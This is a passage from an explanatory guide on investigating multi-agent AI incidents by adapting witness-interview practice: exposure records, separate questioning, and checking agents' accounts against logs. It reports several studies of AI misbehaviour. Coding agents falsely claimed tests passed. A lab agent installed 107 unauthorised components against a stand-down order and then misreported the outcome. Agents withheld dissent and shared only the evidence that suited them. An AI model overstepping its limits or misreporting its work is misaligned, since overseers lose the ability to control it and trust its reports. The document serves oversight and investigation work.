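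The false posts made up almost 2% of the training text, so a few articles in a developer's much larger collection might have less effect. An investigator can rule this route out by questioning the same model version that ran during the incident. If only a newer version is available, the exposure record should include the date that version's training data ends and the date the first accounts of the event appeared. Web searches are easier to deal with, because any published account an agent finds this way enters its context and the log.

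### How often agents adopt a peer's answer

The exposure record lists what an agent read but can't establish whether the reading changed the agent's report. Several experiments have measured how often models give up their own answers after seeing those of others. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 4,838 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after other agents had argued for a wrong answer. Claude 4 Sonnet gave up 15% of the answers it had got right alone, GPT-5 27% and Qwen3-32B 69%.

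The researchers also had the discussion summarized and asked each model again with only the summary in its context. GPT-5 now gave up only 3% of its correct answers, but Qwen3-32B still gave up 52%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure rose from 62% to 85%. Questioning an agent alone after a discussion may therefore recover its original answer with some models but not others.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether a model can disregard other agents' claims when told to. When they instructed GPT-4o to settle on its own answer first and justify any change, the share of correct answers it abandoned fell from 46% to 18%. These models are no longer current, and they were answering general questions. An agent with the relevant log line in its context might be harder to sway.

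Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found much less conformity than Xu and colleagues did. They showed 12 open models the same wrong answer from seven peers, and the models adopted it in 13.3% of trials. When the models reasoned before answering, the rate fell to 6.7%. The peers in Xu and colleagues' experiment also presented false evidence, which may explain part of the difference, but the questions and models differed too.

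The peers' labels also affected conformity. It rose to 17.4% when Soffer and colleagues described both the model and its peers as AI assistants, in contrast to human participants, and fell to 4.2% when the peers belonged to a different, arbitrarily named group. People conform much less when even one other person gives the right answer, but a correct peer from the same group as the majority made no clear difference to the models. The exposure record should therefore include how each message identified its sender, and an investigator should not assume that one correct message protected the agents that read it.

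Agents may also state one view in private and another in a group. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) ran discussions among 20 agents about policies such as a compulsory return to the office. YS instructed 16 agents in each group to oppose the policy privately, and asked them in private what they really thought before the discussion began. During the discussion, 64% to 94% of these agents' views came across as neutral or supportive, depending on the model.

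This is weaker evidence about witnesses than it appears from the figures, because the prompts gave the agents their private views and told them that they wanted to fit in. When the prompts left out both that goal and the claim that most others supported the policy, the rates were still 52% to 92%, but the agents were playing assigned roles even then. The experiment shows that an agent can say something different in a shared channel than it would alone, but not that agents form private beliefs about an incident and then hide them.

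### Which human processes have a counterpart

Human witnesses adopt each other's details out of politeness, trust or false memory. Of these, trust in a better-informed source has the clearest counterpart in language models. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) had six models vote on whether to display an apple or a banana in a room. The prompt gave each model a preference and stated that its peers preferred the other fruit. Five of the models switched more often when the prompt also stated that the peers had seen the room. An agent may similarly defer to the database agent on a question about the database.

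The same experiment tested for something like politeness. Neither fruit was the correct choice, so a model had little reason to think its peers were right. Four models still switched more often when the vote was public than when it was secret. GPT-5.1 did so only after the researchers added that the vote would affect its performance review or that it would keep working with the same people. These models respond to social cues much as people do, but that doesn't show they want approval, since they may be reproducing how people behave in their training data.

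Bito and colleagues also found that the two kinds of cue changed the internal activity of one Llama model in different directions in its earlier layers. The analysis is preliminary, and two different sentences could produce different activity even if the model had nothing like separate motives. An earlier paper, *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025), gave models private and public evidence of equal strength. The models favoured the private evidence in an investment task with little uncertainty and the public evidence in a more uncertain legal task. The paper suggests that something like social pressure may influence the models in the legal task, but a model that treated its private evidence as less reliable would make the same choice.

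Memory distortion applies to agents mostly by analogy, since a new message does not alter the earlier text in an agent's context, and an investigator with a saved copy can still read the original. But agents, like people, do confuse sources. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave six open models some word pairs and had them complete others. The models always recognised the words they had produced when asked immediately, but when asked after a whole block of pairs, without feedback, they recognised only 38% and attributed the rest to the user.

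The confusion may be worse when agents share more than text. In *Mine or Yours?* (2026), researchers inserted one model's internal memory directly into another. After an adjustment to the method, a Qwen model correctly identified its own assigned priority in 95% of answers but was still poor at identifying its partner's. Such an exchange also leaves no message for an investigator to read. Most agents exchange text, but they can also lose track of a source when a summary replaces their context. The investigator therefore needs to check the transcript when an agent says it saw something itself.

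### An exposure record for the deleted table

The record below covers the three agents that blamed the deployment agent for deleting the customer table. We assume that the support agent saw the failed logins and that the coordinator asked the billing agent its leading question, and we add a notes file that the database agent shared. The record includes each agent's own observations so the investigator can see which details an agent could have reported without help.

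| Agent | Item | Route | Time | Read or merely available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database agent | Deletion command under the deployment agent's name in the activity log | Own observation | 02:17 | Read |
| Database agent | Coordinator's summary, based on the database agent's own message | Summary | 02:40 | Read |
| Support agent | Customers' failed logins | Own observation | From 02:14 | Read |
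| Support agent | Database agent's message about the script | Direct message | 02:20 | Read |
| Support agent | Notes file with the script's name | Shared file | From 02:31 | Available; no opening logged |
| Billing agent | Database agent's message about the script | Direct message | From 02:20 | Available; not in context |
| Billing agent | Notes file with the script's name | Shared file | From 02:31 | Available; no opening logged |
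| Billing agent | Coordinator's summary of the database agent's message | Summary | 02:40 | Read |
| Billing agent | "Please confirm that the deployment agent ran the cleanup script" | Wording of a question | 02:45 | Read |
| All three | "What happened to the customer table?" | Wording of a question | 08:30 | Read |
| All three | Published accounts of the deletion | Later training | None before 08:30 | Not available; same model versions as at 02:14 |

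The record contains no observations by the billing agent. If its report includes the script's name and the summary did not, the investigator should check whether the agent opened the notes file without leaving a log entry.

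## Taking each agent's account separately

An investigator can keep the exposure record short by taking each agent's account before the agents see one another's. Police and courts do this with human witnesses, and the procedure below adapts their methods to agents. Experiments on AI systems support some of the steps, but the sequence as a whole rests on analogy with human witnesses.

### How police and courts keep accounts apart

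Police normally interview witnesses separately so that they can't borrow details from each other's accounts. Witnesses who have agreed on a false story also tend to contradict each other when asked about something they didn't prepare. The committee that drafted the US federal rule on excluding witnesses had both reasons in mind when it described exclusion as a way of "discouraging and exposing fabrication, inaccuracy, and collusion", in a note quoted in Crushendo's *FRE 615*.

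Police officers are witnesses after a police shooting. In England and Wales, under guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for the police, they should generally not confer before giving their accounts. If they do need to discuss something, they must record when and where they talked, with whom, what about and why, which creates a small exposure record.

Separate interviews help less if they come late, and after a large incident the police may need weeks to interview everyone. For such cases, Gabbert, Hope and Fisher, in *Protecting Eyewitness Evidence*, developed the Self-Administered Interview, a booklet that witnesses complete alone soon after the event. They first picture the scene again and write down everything they remember without guessing. Then they describe the people involved, sketch the scene, and answer questions on matters such as the lighting and whether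 anything blocked their view. Because every witness gets the same printed questions, no interviewer can carry details from one witness to the next.

In the first trial, 55 people watched a film of an attempted car break-in. Those who completed the booklet reported an average of 70.7 correct details, compared with 41.5 for people who wrote down what they remembered without it. People questioned by a trained interviewer reported 84.5, not significantly more than the booklet group. In the second trial, half of the 42 participants completed the booklet straight after the film and the other half gave no account. A week later, the booklet group recalled 62.0 correct details and the others 45.9. The booklet group was also more accurate, with 93% of its details correct against 88%.

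*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Self-Administered Interview©* (Horry, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) combined 19 studies and found a similar pattern. First accounts in the booklet contained about 23 more correct details than other written accounts, but also about three more errors, so they were slightly less accurate overall. Later accounts from the same witnesses were fuller and more accurate than those of witnesses who had not used the booklet. Police forces in Norway, the Netherlands, Sweden and Germany have adopted the booklet, and the College of Policing recommends it for incidents with many witnesses.

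However, an early account does not reliably protect a witness from contamination. In *The effect of response modality on witness statements* (Gomes, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 93 students watched a film about two men hiding a body, and two thirds of them gave an early account using the booklet's questions. Four days later, everyone read a news report containing false details. In the final test, those who had given an early account recalled more but were just as susceptible to the false details. Some earlier experiments had found that an early account protected witnesses against a false news report or misleading questions, but another, which used a modified booklet, found no protection against discussion with a fellow witness. The benefit to memory is also uncertain. *The efficacy of the Self-Administered Interview in minimising the misinformation effect* (Bird, Wiener and Attard-Johnson)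 found that the booklet improved immediate recall but did not lead to more correct information one to two weeks later.

The most dependable benefit of an early account is that it records what the witness reported before hearing from anyone else, so an interviewer can notice when a later account contains something new. This is also the main benefit for AI agents, because a saved context does not fade as human memory does.

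US federal courts continue the separation at trial. Under Rule 615 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge must exclude witnesses from the courtroom if a party asks, so that they can't hear each other testify. A few people may stay, including the parties and anyone whose presence is essential to a party's case. Since December 2023, the rule has also expressly allowed judges to prohibit others from disclosing trial testimony to excluded witnesses and to prohibit those witnesses from accessing it.

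Capra, Saltzburg and Arguello (2023), in *Evidence*, reprint the official explanation of this change. Many courts had already applied the old rule outside the courtroom, although its text did not mention this. Others had limited it to the courtroom. The rule is meant to stop witnesses from tailoring their testimony to what others have said, which they can do just as well after reading a transcript as after listening in court. Judges may also forbid lawyers to pass testimony on to an excluded witness. They decide case by case whether these wider orders are necessary. States have begun to follow, and the North Dakota Courts amended their rule in March 2025.

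The wider orders are the closer model for AI agents, because agents get most of their information by reading. Putting agents in separate contexts has little effect if each can open a folder containing the others' reports. The rule covers only testimony at trial, however, so it cannot undo the effects of conversations that witnesses had months earlier.

### Stopping the exchange and saving the evidence

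The first step with agents is to stop them from writing about the incident where other agents can read it. In the deleted-table example, the database agent posted its message six minutes after the deletion, so a human would rarely react in time. The company would have to set up its software in advance to restrict the shared channel, the notes file and the coordinator's summaries, for instance when a production table disappears. The software should also stop agents from reading what is already there. These two restrictions correspond to the two orders that Rule 615 now allows, one against disclosing testimony and one against accessing it.

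A complete freeze could make the incident worse, because the agents may need to communicate to restore the table or answer customers. Drawing on the police guidance, the company can compromise by letting necessary messages through, adding them to the exposure record and, as far as possible, limiting them to what an agent should do next. An instruction to restore last night's backup contaminates an agent's account less than an explanation of who deleted the table. The company can pause any agent it doesn't need for the recovery.

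The second step is to save everything before questioning any agent. The investigator should copy each agent's transcript and current context, the shared stores, and the history of who read and wrote what. The contexts are the most urgent because the software may replace an active agent's context with a summary at any time. The investigator should also save the model version, instructions, settings and tools, which will be needed to question the agent later.

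Many companies already store much of this for other reasons. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes how LangGraph, a framework for building agents, saves a checkpoint of the message history and tool results at every step so that an agent can resume after a failure. An investigator could use a checkpoint to question a copy of the agent, but it has no separate entry for why the agent did something. For example, two agents may run the same command to check a database connection, one because it is working through a list and the other because it recognised an error code.

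Vispute and Kadam therefore propose that agents record their intention, observation and conclusion at each step of their work. These entries would still be an agent's own statements and might not reflect why it acted. But unlike a later explanation, the agent would often write them before reading any other account of the incident.

### Questioning a live agent or a saved copy

In the third step, the investigator loads each agent's saved context into a separate copy and asks that copy for an account. Questioning the live agent is easier but has two drawbacks. The question and answer enter its context, where they can influence its later work and reports. The live agent may also look for more information before it answers. If the billing agent opens the shared notes file at 08:31 to be more helpful, it may present the database agent's details as part of its own account.

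A saved copy avoids both problems if the investigator removes its tools, because it can then report only what is in its context. The investigator can also question the same copy repeatedly from the same starting point. A detail that appears in only one of five answers may be invented. Since all five answers come from the same context, the investigator should not count them as independent reports.

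A copy can be incomplete because agents often keep notes in files outside their context. If the investigator later gives the copy access to files, those files should be the versions saved at the time of the incident. Sometimes the investigator can only question the live agent, for example because the provider doesn't let customers save the full context. The investigator should then save whatever is available and disconnect the agent from shared channels before asking anything.

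Even when questioned separately, a copy of the support agent may still repeat what it read in the 02:20 message. The investigator can later remove the message and ask again, but should take the first account from the unaltered context.

Developers sometimes retire a model before an investigation is over. A newer model can read the old agent's context and describe what happened, but as a reviewer rather than the original witness. It may interpret the same text differently, and its training data may include published accounts of the incident. The investigator should label its answer as a review and rely on what the original agent wrote at the time.

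When a witness in a US court can no longer recall an event well enough to testify fully, Rule 803(5) allows the court to hear a record that the witness made while the memory was fresh, provided it accurately reflects what the witness knew. A stored first account could serve the same purpose for a retired model. This is a good reason to question agents within hours, even if nobody plans to read the answers until much later.

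### Asking without supplying the answer

The fourth step is to begin with an open question. Witnesses using the Self-Administered Interview give a free account before they answer anything specific, and federal courts generally don't allow leading questions when a lawyer questions their own side's witness. There is also some evidence from AI agents, since Wu and colleagues found that agents did worse when a request contained a plausible but wrong suggestion. In the deleted-table example, a contaminating question would be:

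> "The database agent has confirmed that the deployment agent deleted the customer table with a cleanup script at 02:14. Does this match what you saw?"

This question supplies the culprit, the method and the time, and it presents another agent's report as confirmed. An agent that had seen nothing could simply agree. A better question would be:

> "Describe in order what you did, read and noticed between 02:00 and 03:00. Mark each statement as observed, told or inferred, and cite the log entry or message it is based on. If you don't know something, say so instead of guessing."

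The better question doesn't mention the customer table, so an agent that brings up the deletion must have got the idea from its context or inferred it. The marks help the investigator find out which. The hour-long window also conceals the exact time of the deletion.

The answer to an open question may leave out a lot, so the investigator should follow it with more specific questions that still don't suggest an answer. "What do you know about the customer table?" is a reasonable next question for every agent. The investigator should mention the script only to agents that have already brought it up, and then ask how they know about it. In place of the booklet's questions about lighting and obstructed views, the investigator can ask which logs an agent opened, what period they covered and whether the software cut any output short.

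The fifth step is to keep other reports out of everything the agent reads, including the question. An incident ticket titled "Deployment agent deleted customer table" contaminates the account as much as a leading question does. Notes that the software loads automatically from shared memory can do the same. If an AI agent conducts the interviews, it should start each one with a new context and the same list of questions, because human interviewers are known to carry details from one witness to the next.

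Sometimes an investigator has to show an agent a document, perhaps to ask what an entry means. The investigator should do this only after the agent has given its first account, and should store the document with the answer. Courts have a comparable safeguard. Under Rule 612, when a witness uses a document to refresh their memory while testifying, the other side is generally entitled to inspect it and question the witness about it.

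### Marking claims and storing the first account

In the sixth step, the agent marks each of its claims as observed, told or inferred. A claim is observed if it appeared in a record the agent opened or in the output of a command the agent ran. A claim from a message, summary or question is told, even if the agent believes it. A claim is inferred if the agent worked it out for itself. Courts make a similar distinction under Rule 602, which allows ordinary witnesses to testify only about matters they know personally.

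These marks would separate the three reports of the deleted table. The database agent observed a log entry naming the deployment agent but only inferred that the deployment agent had run the command, since someone else could have used the same account. The support agent observed the failed logins but should mark the script as told. The billing agent observed nothing relevant and should mark its whole report as told.

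Agents can get these marks wrong. Ranjan and colleagues found that after a delay, models attributed most of their own earlier answers to the user. Each mark should therefore point to an entry in the transcript, so the investigator can check whether a claim marked as observed came from a log or from a message about the log.

The seventh step is to store each agent's first account before any agent sees another's. The investigator should save it with the exact question, the time and the model version, somewhere the agents can't read or change it. Later accounts should be saved beside the first one, never over it. Then, if the billing agent names the script only after reading the notes file, the investigator can see when the detail appeared.

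### Checking accounts against the records

Separation prevents agents from copying each other but does not make their accounts complete or accurate. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which coding agents worked for real developers, most of them using Anthropic's Claude Code. They compared each agent's final message with the log of its actions. On average, the message mentioned 9.4% of the actions. When a language model tried to reconstruct the types of action from the message alone, its average score was 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match.

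The one-in-eleven figure partly reflects how short the messages were. A typical session contained 59 actions and a typical message made four claims, and the researchers matched each claim to at most one action. Four claims could cover no more than 7% of 59 actions, even if one of them correctly summarised twenty edits. These were also ordinary closing messages, and no investigator had asked for a full account. The finding means that an investigator can conclude very little from an action's absence from such a report, not that agents hid ten elevenths of their work.

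False claims are a more serious problem. One agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had only searched the test files. Another reported that it had submitted a proposed code change, but according to the log, it had only inspected an automated check and some configuration files. When the researchers checked 99 claims by hand, they found support in the log for 36, while an AI judge accepted 66. These were claims that simple matching rules could not settle, so the results don't give an error rate for reports in general. But the gap is a good reason not to leave this check entirely to another model.

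Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further agents departed from their plans, the more their reports resembled the plan instead of what they had done (rank correlation 0.55). The measure is crude, because it compares broad types of action and most reports contain only a few claims. The data also don't show why the drift occurs. Still, the finding suggests that if a coordinator gives two agents the same plan, both may report a planned step that neither carried out, even if they never communicated about the incident. An investigator can check for this by comparing each account with the plan as well as the log.

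The way someone asks for an account can also change what the agent describes. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) reports an incident at a University of Cincinnati laboratory. The lab's main agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had recommended installing a software tool, and an oversight agent had told it to stand down. Six hours later, the head of the lab forwarded an article about the tool for discussion. The agent recommended the tool again, and the head of the lab replied "continué", meaning "keep talking". The agent treated this as approval. Within minutes it installed 107 unauthorised components and overwrote the list of the lab's existing components. It also tried to run a command as administrator, but the system blocked it.

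About 18 hours after the incident, the agent sent the oversight agent an unprompted message describing a technical problem. It wrote that the installation had failed because a required program was missing and the agent lacked the rights to install it. The agent did not report that the installation was unauthorised. It was also misleading about the result, because according to the logs the 107 components had been installed successfully. When the head of the lab later debriefed the agent with structured questions, it described a breach of its instructions and said the article had seemed important enough to override the order to stand down.

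Cuadros and Maiga conclude that investigators should use structured questions instead of relying on unprompted reports. The agent's first message left out the most important fact, but what people said to the agent may have contaminated the debrief. The head of the lab had already told the agent, when he stopped the installation, that he had not approved it. The published excerpts also contain the agent's answers without the questions. In one answer the agent blames a "weighting error", and the paper calls the failure a "directive weighting error". Readers can't tell whether the agent or the questioner introduced the idea.

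A single incident can't show which kind of questioning is more accurate in general. An investigator who asks an open question first, then structured ones, and stores both answers could at least see what the structured questions added. Cuadros and Maiga treat the debrief as a generated story and take their facts mainly from the logs. Even checks of the system can miss things. The oversight agent's first review found one unauthorised package but missed the 107 components and the damaged list, which were found only in a fuller review three days after the incident.

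Logs are most useful when the agent can't alter them. Vispute and Kadam propose separate recorders for an agent's tool calls, shell commands and file changes. The agent could read these logs but not edit them, and another program would compare them with the agent's own record. They mention an agent that reported searching the Montreal region when its command had specified Ashburn. Independent logs can expose this kind of error even if the agent's explanation is sincere. The proposal is at an early stage, and Vispute and Kadam don't report how many errors the comparison catches.

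Some claims can't be checked against a list of commands. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) audited Lita, a companion agent that nine of their colleagues used for about a month. Lita described itself as changing through its conversations, but the code meant to accumulate these changes had never worked, because it compared entries by splitting them into words at the spaces and Lita's Japanese entries had no spaces. The users still rated Lita's memory of past conversations above the midpoint of the scale. Ikeda and Ishikawa found the fault only by examining the source code and the records of what Lita had stored.

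They classified each of the agent's claims as supported, contradicted or unresolved, and an investigator can do the same with first accounts. In the deleted-table example, login records would support the support agent's claim that customers' logins failed from 02:14. If the billing agent marked the script as observed, its transcript would contradict this by showing that it had only read a summary. The claim that the deployment agent ran the script would remain unresolved as long as an engineer could have used the same user account. To settle it, the investigator would need a record that distinguishes the two users, such as the deployment server's log of the commands it ran.

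## Letting agents compare accounts afterwards

Separating witnesses keeps their accounts independent, but it can also lose information. A witness who never talks to the others can't hear that one of them remembers the car differently, or be reminded of something they left out. Annelies Vredeveldt, a Dutch legal psychologist, and her colleagues have therefore tested interviewing witnesses separately first and then together.

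### What witnesses gain and lose by talking

In a 2017 experiment by this group, people watched a film of a violent event and described it alone. Some pairs then gave a second interview together and others gave it separately, before everyone gave a final interview alone. The pairs interviewed together gave as much correct information overall as the separate pairs and made fewer errors. The discussion also disrupted their recall, and they left out more of what they had already reported. In the final interview, they added more new details than the separate pairs, apparently because the discussion had helped them remember.

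The group also interviewed theatregoers about a week after they had seen a play with a rape and murder scene. Pinker reports in *A Pair of Witnesses Can Be Better Than One* that 36 of the 53 had come as couples and gave joint interviews, while the other 17 were interviewed alone. The couples did not remember more, but they made fewer errors. Those who repeated, rephrased or added to what their partner said remembered the most.

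These results seem to conflict with experiments on memory conformity, in which witnesses adopted each other's mistakes. Vredeveldt, Kesteloo and van Koppen (2018), in *Writing Alone or Together*, attribute the difference to method. Conformity experiments track a few details chosen in advance. Joint interview experiments show both witnesses the same event and count all their spontaneous errors. If only one witness has misremembered something, the other can often correct it. Discussion can therefore spread a particular error and still reduce the total number of errors.

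The reduction may be modest, though. Vredeveldt and van Koppen (2018), in *Recounting a Common Experience*, showed 75 pairs of strangers a 70-second film of a car chase. Everyone first described it alone, then two thirds of the pairs were interviewed together and the rest separately. Over these two interviews, the joint pairs reported 54 to 55 correct details and 11 to 12 errors, depending on their instructions. The separate pairs reported 58 correct details and 15 errors, but the difference in correct details was not significant. The comparison was exploratory, and the difference in errors was no longer significant once the researchers added a third interview.

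Some of the improvement may also come from reporting less. In the joint interview, pairs dropped 26% to 30% of their earlier errors and 21% of their earlier correct details, compared with 18% and 11% for separate pairs. Thorley (2018) counted two studies in which groups recalled less correct information about a crime than the same number of separate witnesses, and two that found no difference.

Joint writing had a clearer drawback in a study of 86 Dutch police officers by Vredeveldt and colleagues. Pairs of officers arrested a suspicious man in a training exercise and then wrote reports. A joint report contained 28% less information than two separate reports combined, and it was no more accurate. The researchers suggest that police culture discourages officers from correcting each other. When officers wrote their own reports first, 3.9% of the details in their joint reports were wrong, compared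 with 7.1% when they wrote jointly from the start.

Joint interviews have been tried only on a small scale in real investigations. In *Collaborative interviewing of eyewitnesses* (2024), van Rosmalen and Vredeveldt describe five pairs of police officers or ambulance workers who had witnessed the same shooting or suspected homicide scene. Detectives interviewed them separately and then, on average ten weeks later, together. The joint interviews produced an average of 131 new details, but the pairs left out about two thirds of what they had reported before. No comparison group had a second separate interview, so the new details may have come from the extra questioning or from things the witnesses had heard between interviews. Van Rosmalen told VU Amsterdam that police should still interview witnesses individually first, and that joint interviews can help when an investigation stalls.

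### What agents gain and lose by talking

Comparing accounts can help AI agents because they often hold different evidence, even though they don't need a conversation to restore a faded memory. One agent's log entry might expose another agent's mistake or lead the other agent to reread something it left out. Experiments on group problem-solving show how often such corrections succeed, although none of those described here involved reconstructing an incident.

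*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 human group chats with discussions among three AI agents. Humans and agents each answered a logic puzzle alone, choosing which cards to turn over to test a rule, and then discussed it in their groups. The human groups' average score rose from 0.59 to 0.71 out of 1, and the AI groups' scores rose by 0.02 to 0.12, depending on the models. But 48% of human groups and 22% to 41% of AI groups finished with an average below their best member's starting score.

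When one of the three agents started with the right answer, about half of the AI groups finished with an average score below that agent's. Even when all three started with the right answer, 35% of groups finished with a lower average than they started with. This is a strict measure, because one wrong final answer was enough to lower the average. Still, it shows that discussion can lead agents to abandon a correct answer.

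The result depended largely on whether the majority answer was better than the agents' own. Groups improved when agents switched to a better majority answer, but a single switch to a worse one could leave the group worse off than before the discussion. AI agents followed majorities more often than people did, settled on an answer earlier, and brought up fewer of the ideas that only one member had at the start. A right answer held by one agent survived mainly when someone repeated it early in the discussion.

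Tak and colleagues chose four small models partly because the puzzle is too easy for stronger ones. A group of GPT-5 agents scored 0.98. Stronger agents might discuss a difficult incident just as badly, but this experiment can't show whether they would.

*Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why discussion helps some teams and not others. The researchers tested nine models, including recent ones such as Gemini 3.8 Flash. In their main task, five agents on a hiring panel read a briefing that favoured the weaker of two candidates. Each agent also had private notes, which together showed that the other candidate was stronger. In each of three rounds, every agent publicly recommended a candidate and could share one note. The researchers also asked each agent for its answer in private.

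Their mathematical model uses three rates:

- *c*, the withholding rate, is how often an agent that disagrees with the majority publicly gives the majority's answer anyway.
- *a* is how often an agent that does this also adopts the majority's answer in private.
- *γ* is the net rate at which agents move towards the right answer after seeing disagreement.

Suppose that nearly the whole team is wrong. The few agents with the right answer win others over at a rate of (1 − *c*)*γ*, because only the dissent they voice can persuade anyone. Their number shrinks at a rate of *ca*, as some of them conform and then change their minds. The minority therefore grows only if (1 − *c*)*γ* is greater than *ca*, which means that *c* must be below a critical value:

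*c*\* = *γ* / (*γ* + *a*)

For example, if *γ* is 0.6 and *a* is 0.5, the critical value is about 0.55. A team whose agents hide their disagreement more often than that will tend to stay wrong.

In the experiments, teams gained less from discussion the further their withholding rate rose above this value. The pattern held on the hiring task and two of three other benchmarks, but was unclear on the third. When the researchers made agents always state the majority's answer, the gain nearly disappeared. Preventing them from withholding dissent helped only one of the four models tested, GPT-4o mini, because the other three already gave much the same answers in public and in private.

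Agents also withheld less when instructed that "a lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement", and more when instructed to value cohesion. People may be harder to coach. Vredeveldt and van Koppen told some of their pairs to listen to each other and build on each other's answers, but this did not significantly change how the pairs talked.

Stronger reasoning did not solve the problem. Models that reasoned before answering voiced dissent more often, but also privately adopted the majority's answer more often. Turning reasoning off increased the gain from discussion. The reasoning models also tended to share notes that supported their own choice and withhold notes that pointed to the right one. An investigator who lets agents decide what to share may therefore get a one-sided selection.

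Teams that started with a wrong majority recovered more often than the mathematical model predicted, and they recovered when members shared their private clues. Sharing evidence can therefore help a team correct its answer even when its members conform. The exact rates are unlikely to apply to incident reports, because the agents could communicate only in a fixed format and their private answers may not show what a model would do in other circumstances.

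Developers also report that agents produce more coherent joint work when they share information. *An Agentic Multi-Agent Architecture for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which six agents assess a company's security risks and write to a shared record that all of them can read. In early prototypes, each agent saw only the previous agent's output, and the last ones recommended measures the company could not carry out. Gupta and colleagues credit the shared record with fixing this, but they ran no controlled comparison with and without it. Their repeated tests compared two models, each working as a single agent.

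The shared record may make reports more coherent, but agents that read each other's conclusions can also remove contradictions before an investigator sees them. A contradiction may be the first sign that one of the agents is wrong.

### A better account is not a second witness

Whether agents should compare accounts depends on what the investigator needs. A company that has to restore its customer table needs the most complete and accurate account available, and letting the agents exchange evidence may help produce one. An investigator who wants to know whether the support agent confirms the database agent's report needs accounts recorded before the exchange, because afterwards one agent may have persuaded the other.

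Discussion can also make witnesses more confident than they should be. In *Postincident conferring by law enforcement officers* (Hope, Gabbert and Fraser, 2013), 300 armed officers took part in a staged crime. Those who conferred before finishing their statements were more confident in them than those who did not, but no more accurate. An investigator should not treat an agent's greater certainty after a discussion as new evidence.

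In the Netherlands, two or more police officers regularly sign a single report. When Vredeveldt and colleagues informally asked police experts from 12 other countries, all said their law requires individual reports, although some added that officers don't always comply. A report signed by several officers can look like separate accounts from several witnesses, and so can an incident summary that ends with "all agents agree".

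### Rules for second accounts

An investigator can get both independent accounts and the benefits of discussion by collecting each agent's account before letting the agents compare them. Researchers have tested parts of the sequence below on people or on AI agents, but applying it to incident investigations is an inference from their results.

**Agents' first accounts should be stored before any exchange.** In Hope and colleagues' experiment, officers who wrote their own statements before conferring included none of their colleagues' errors in their final ones. Without that step, as Vredeveldt and colleagues recount, almost half of the errors an officer mentioned in discussion reappeared in at least one teammate's statement. Giving an early account did not protect the students who later read a false news report. This may be because the officers revised their existing statements, while the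 students had to recall the film again. It therefore seems sensible to give each agent its first account to amend, rather than ask for a new one.

As with the first accounts, the investigator should run the comparison on copies of the agents' saved contexts, so that a discussion that goes wrong can be rerun.

Before agents see each other's conclusions, such as who was responsible, the investigator should send them all the same log entries, command outputs and timestamps, including any that contradict an agent's first account. The investigator should choose these records from the transcripts, because agents may share only what supports their own accounts.

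**Agents should submit new conclusions privately, and the investigator should then reveal them together.** If agents answer one after another, the first answer can sway the rest. Tak and colleagues found that showing every agent's initial answer at the start of a discussion modestly improved the results. The prompt should invite disagreement and not require consensus. If two agents still disagree at the end, the investigator should keep both versions.

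**The second account needs a label and a record of every change.** The label should show that the agent wrote the account after an exchange and list what the agent had read. For each change, the investigator should store the old wording, the new wording, the time and the apparent cause. If the agent supplies the cause, it should cite a particular record or message, as in its first account. The investigator can then check whether the agent read that item between its two accounts.

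Suppose that the investigator of the deleted table circulates the database log and a login record. The login record shows that an engineer was using the deployment agent's account at 02:14. The three agents might then change their accounts as follows:

| Agent | Change in the second account | Cause | How the investigator should treat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database agent | "The deployment agent ran the command" becomes "someone using the deployment agent's account ran it" | Login record | As a correction; the evidence for it is the record, not the agent's new opinion |
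| Support agent | Adds that the failed logins produced an error naming the customer table | Database log, which prompted it to reread errors from 02:15 | As the agent's own observation, if its transcript from before the exchange contains the error |
| Billing agent | Adopts the database agent's new wording | Database agent's new conclusion | As a borrowed claim that adds no corroboration |

Separate interviews can miss details like the one the support agent added. The agent's transcript shows that it received the error before anyone mentioned the database log, so the detail can't have come from the exchange. But the log did influence what the agent looked for, so the investigator should also check the rest of the transcript for evidence against the conclusion that the detail supports.

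## Testing a report for borrowed details

Investigators often arrive after the agents have read one another's messages, and must work out which details each agent borrowed. They can trace a detail through the exposure record, check whether the agent could have observed it, look for errors that two reports share, and re-run the agent without the other report. Police and courts already ask human witnesses what they heard from others and what they could see. The search for shared errors comes from the study of manuscripts, and applying it to agents is an inference by analogy. Researchers have tested re-runs on AI agents, mainly to find out why an agent failed at a task or misbehaved, so using them to check a report extends that work.

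### Tracing the detail through the exposure record

Once the exposure record shows that an agent read an item containing the detail, the investigator needs to know what the agent did with that detail. *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) distinguished seeing another agent's message from citing it, checking it and acting on it. Teams of three agents shared a message board while working on software repair tasks that included a test no correct change to the code could pass. Every message had an identifier, so Zhang could follow a claim from one agent to the next.

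Agents usually opened the relevant code or test themselves before endorsing a peer's diagnosis or changing course. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol posted that the test was contradictory, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each verified this before acting. The experiment covered only 42 runs on seven repair tasks, and agents might check less when the evidence is harder to reach.

A report is stronger evidence when the reporting agent has checked the claim for itself. If the support agent read the database agent's message and then opened the activity log, its report would rest on its own reading of the log and could expose a misreading by the database agent. The report would still not be fully independent, because the support agent knew from the message where to look and what to expect. If the support agent instead passed the claim straight to customers, it acted on the claim without adding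 any evidence for it.

Citations are a poor guide to what an agent read, because an agent may have read every earlier post without citing any. In one set of Zhang's runs, between 88% and 92% of each agent's posts cited an earlier post. In another set, with the same model and tools but different instructions, between 22% and 27% did.

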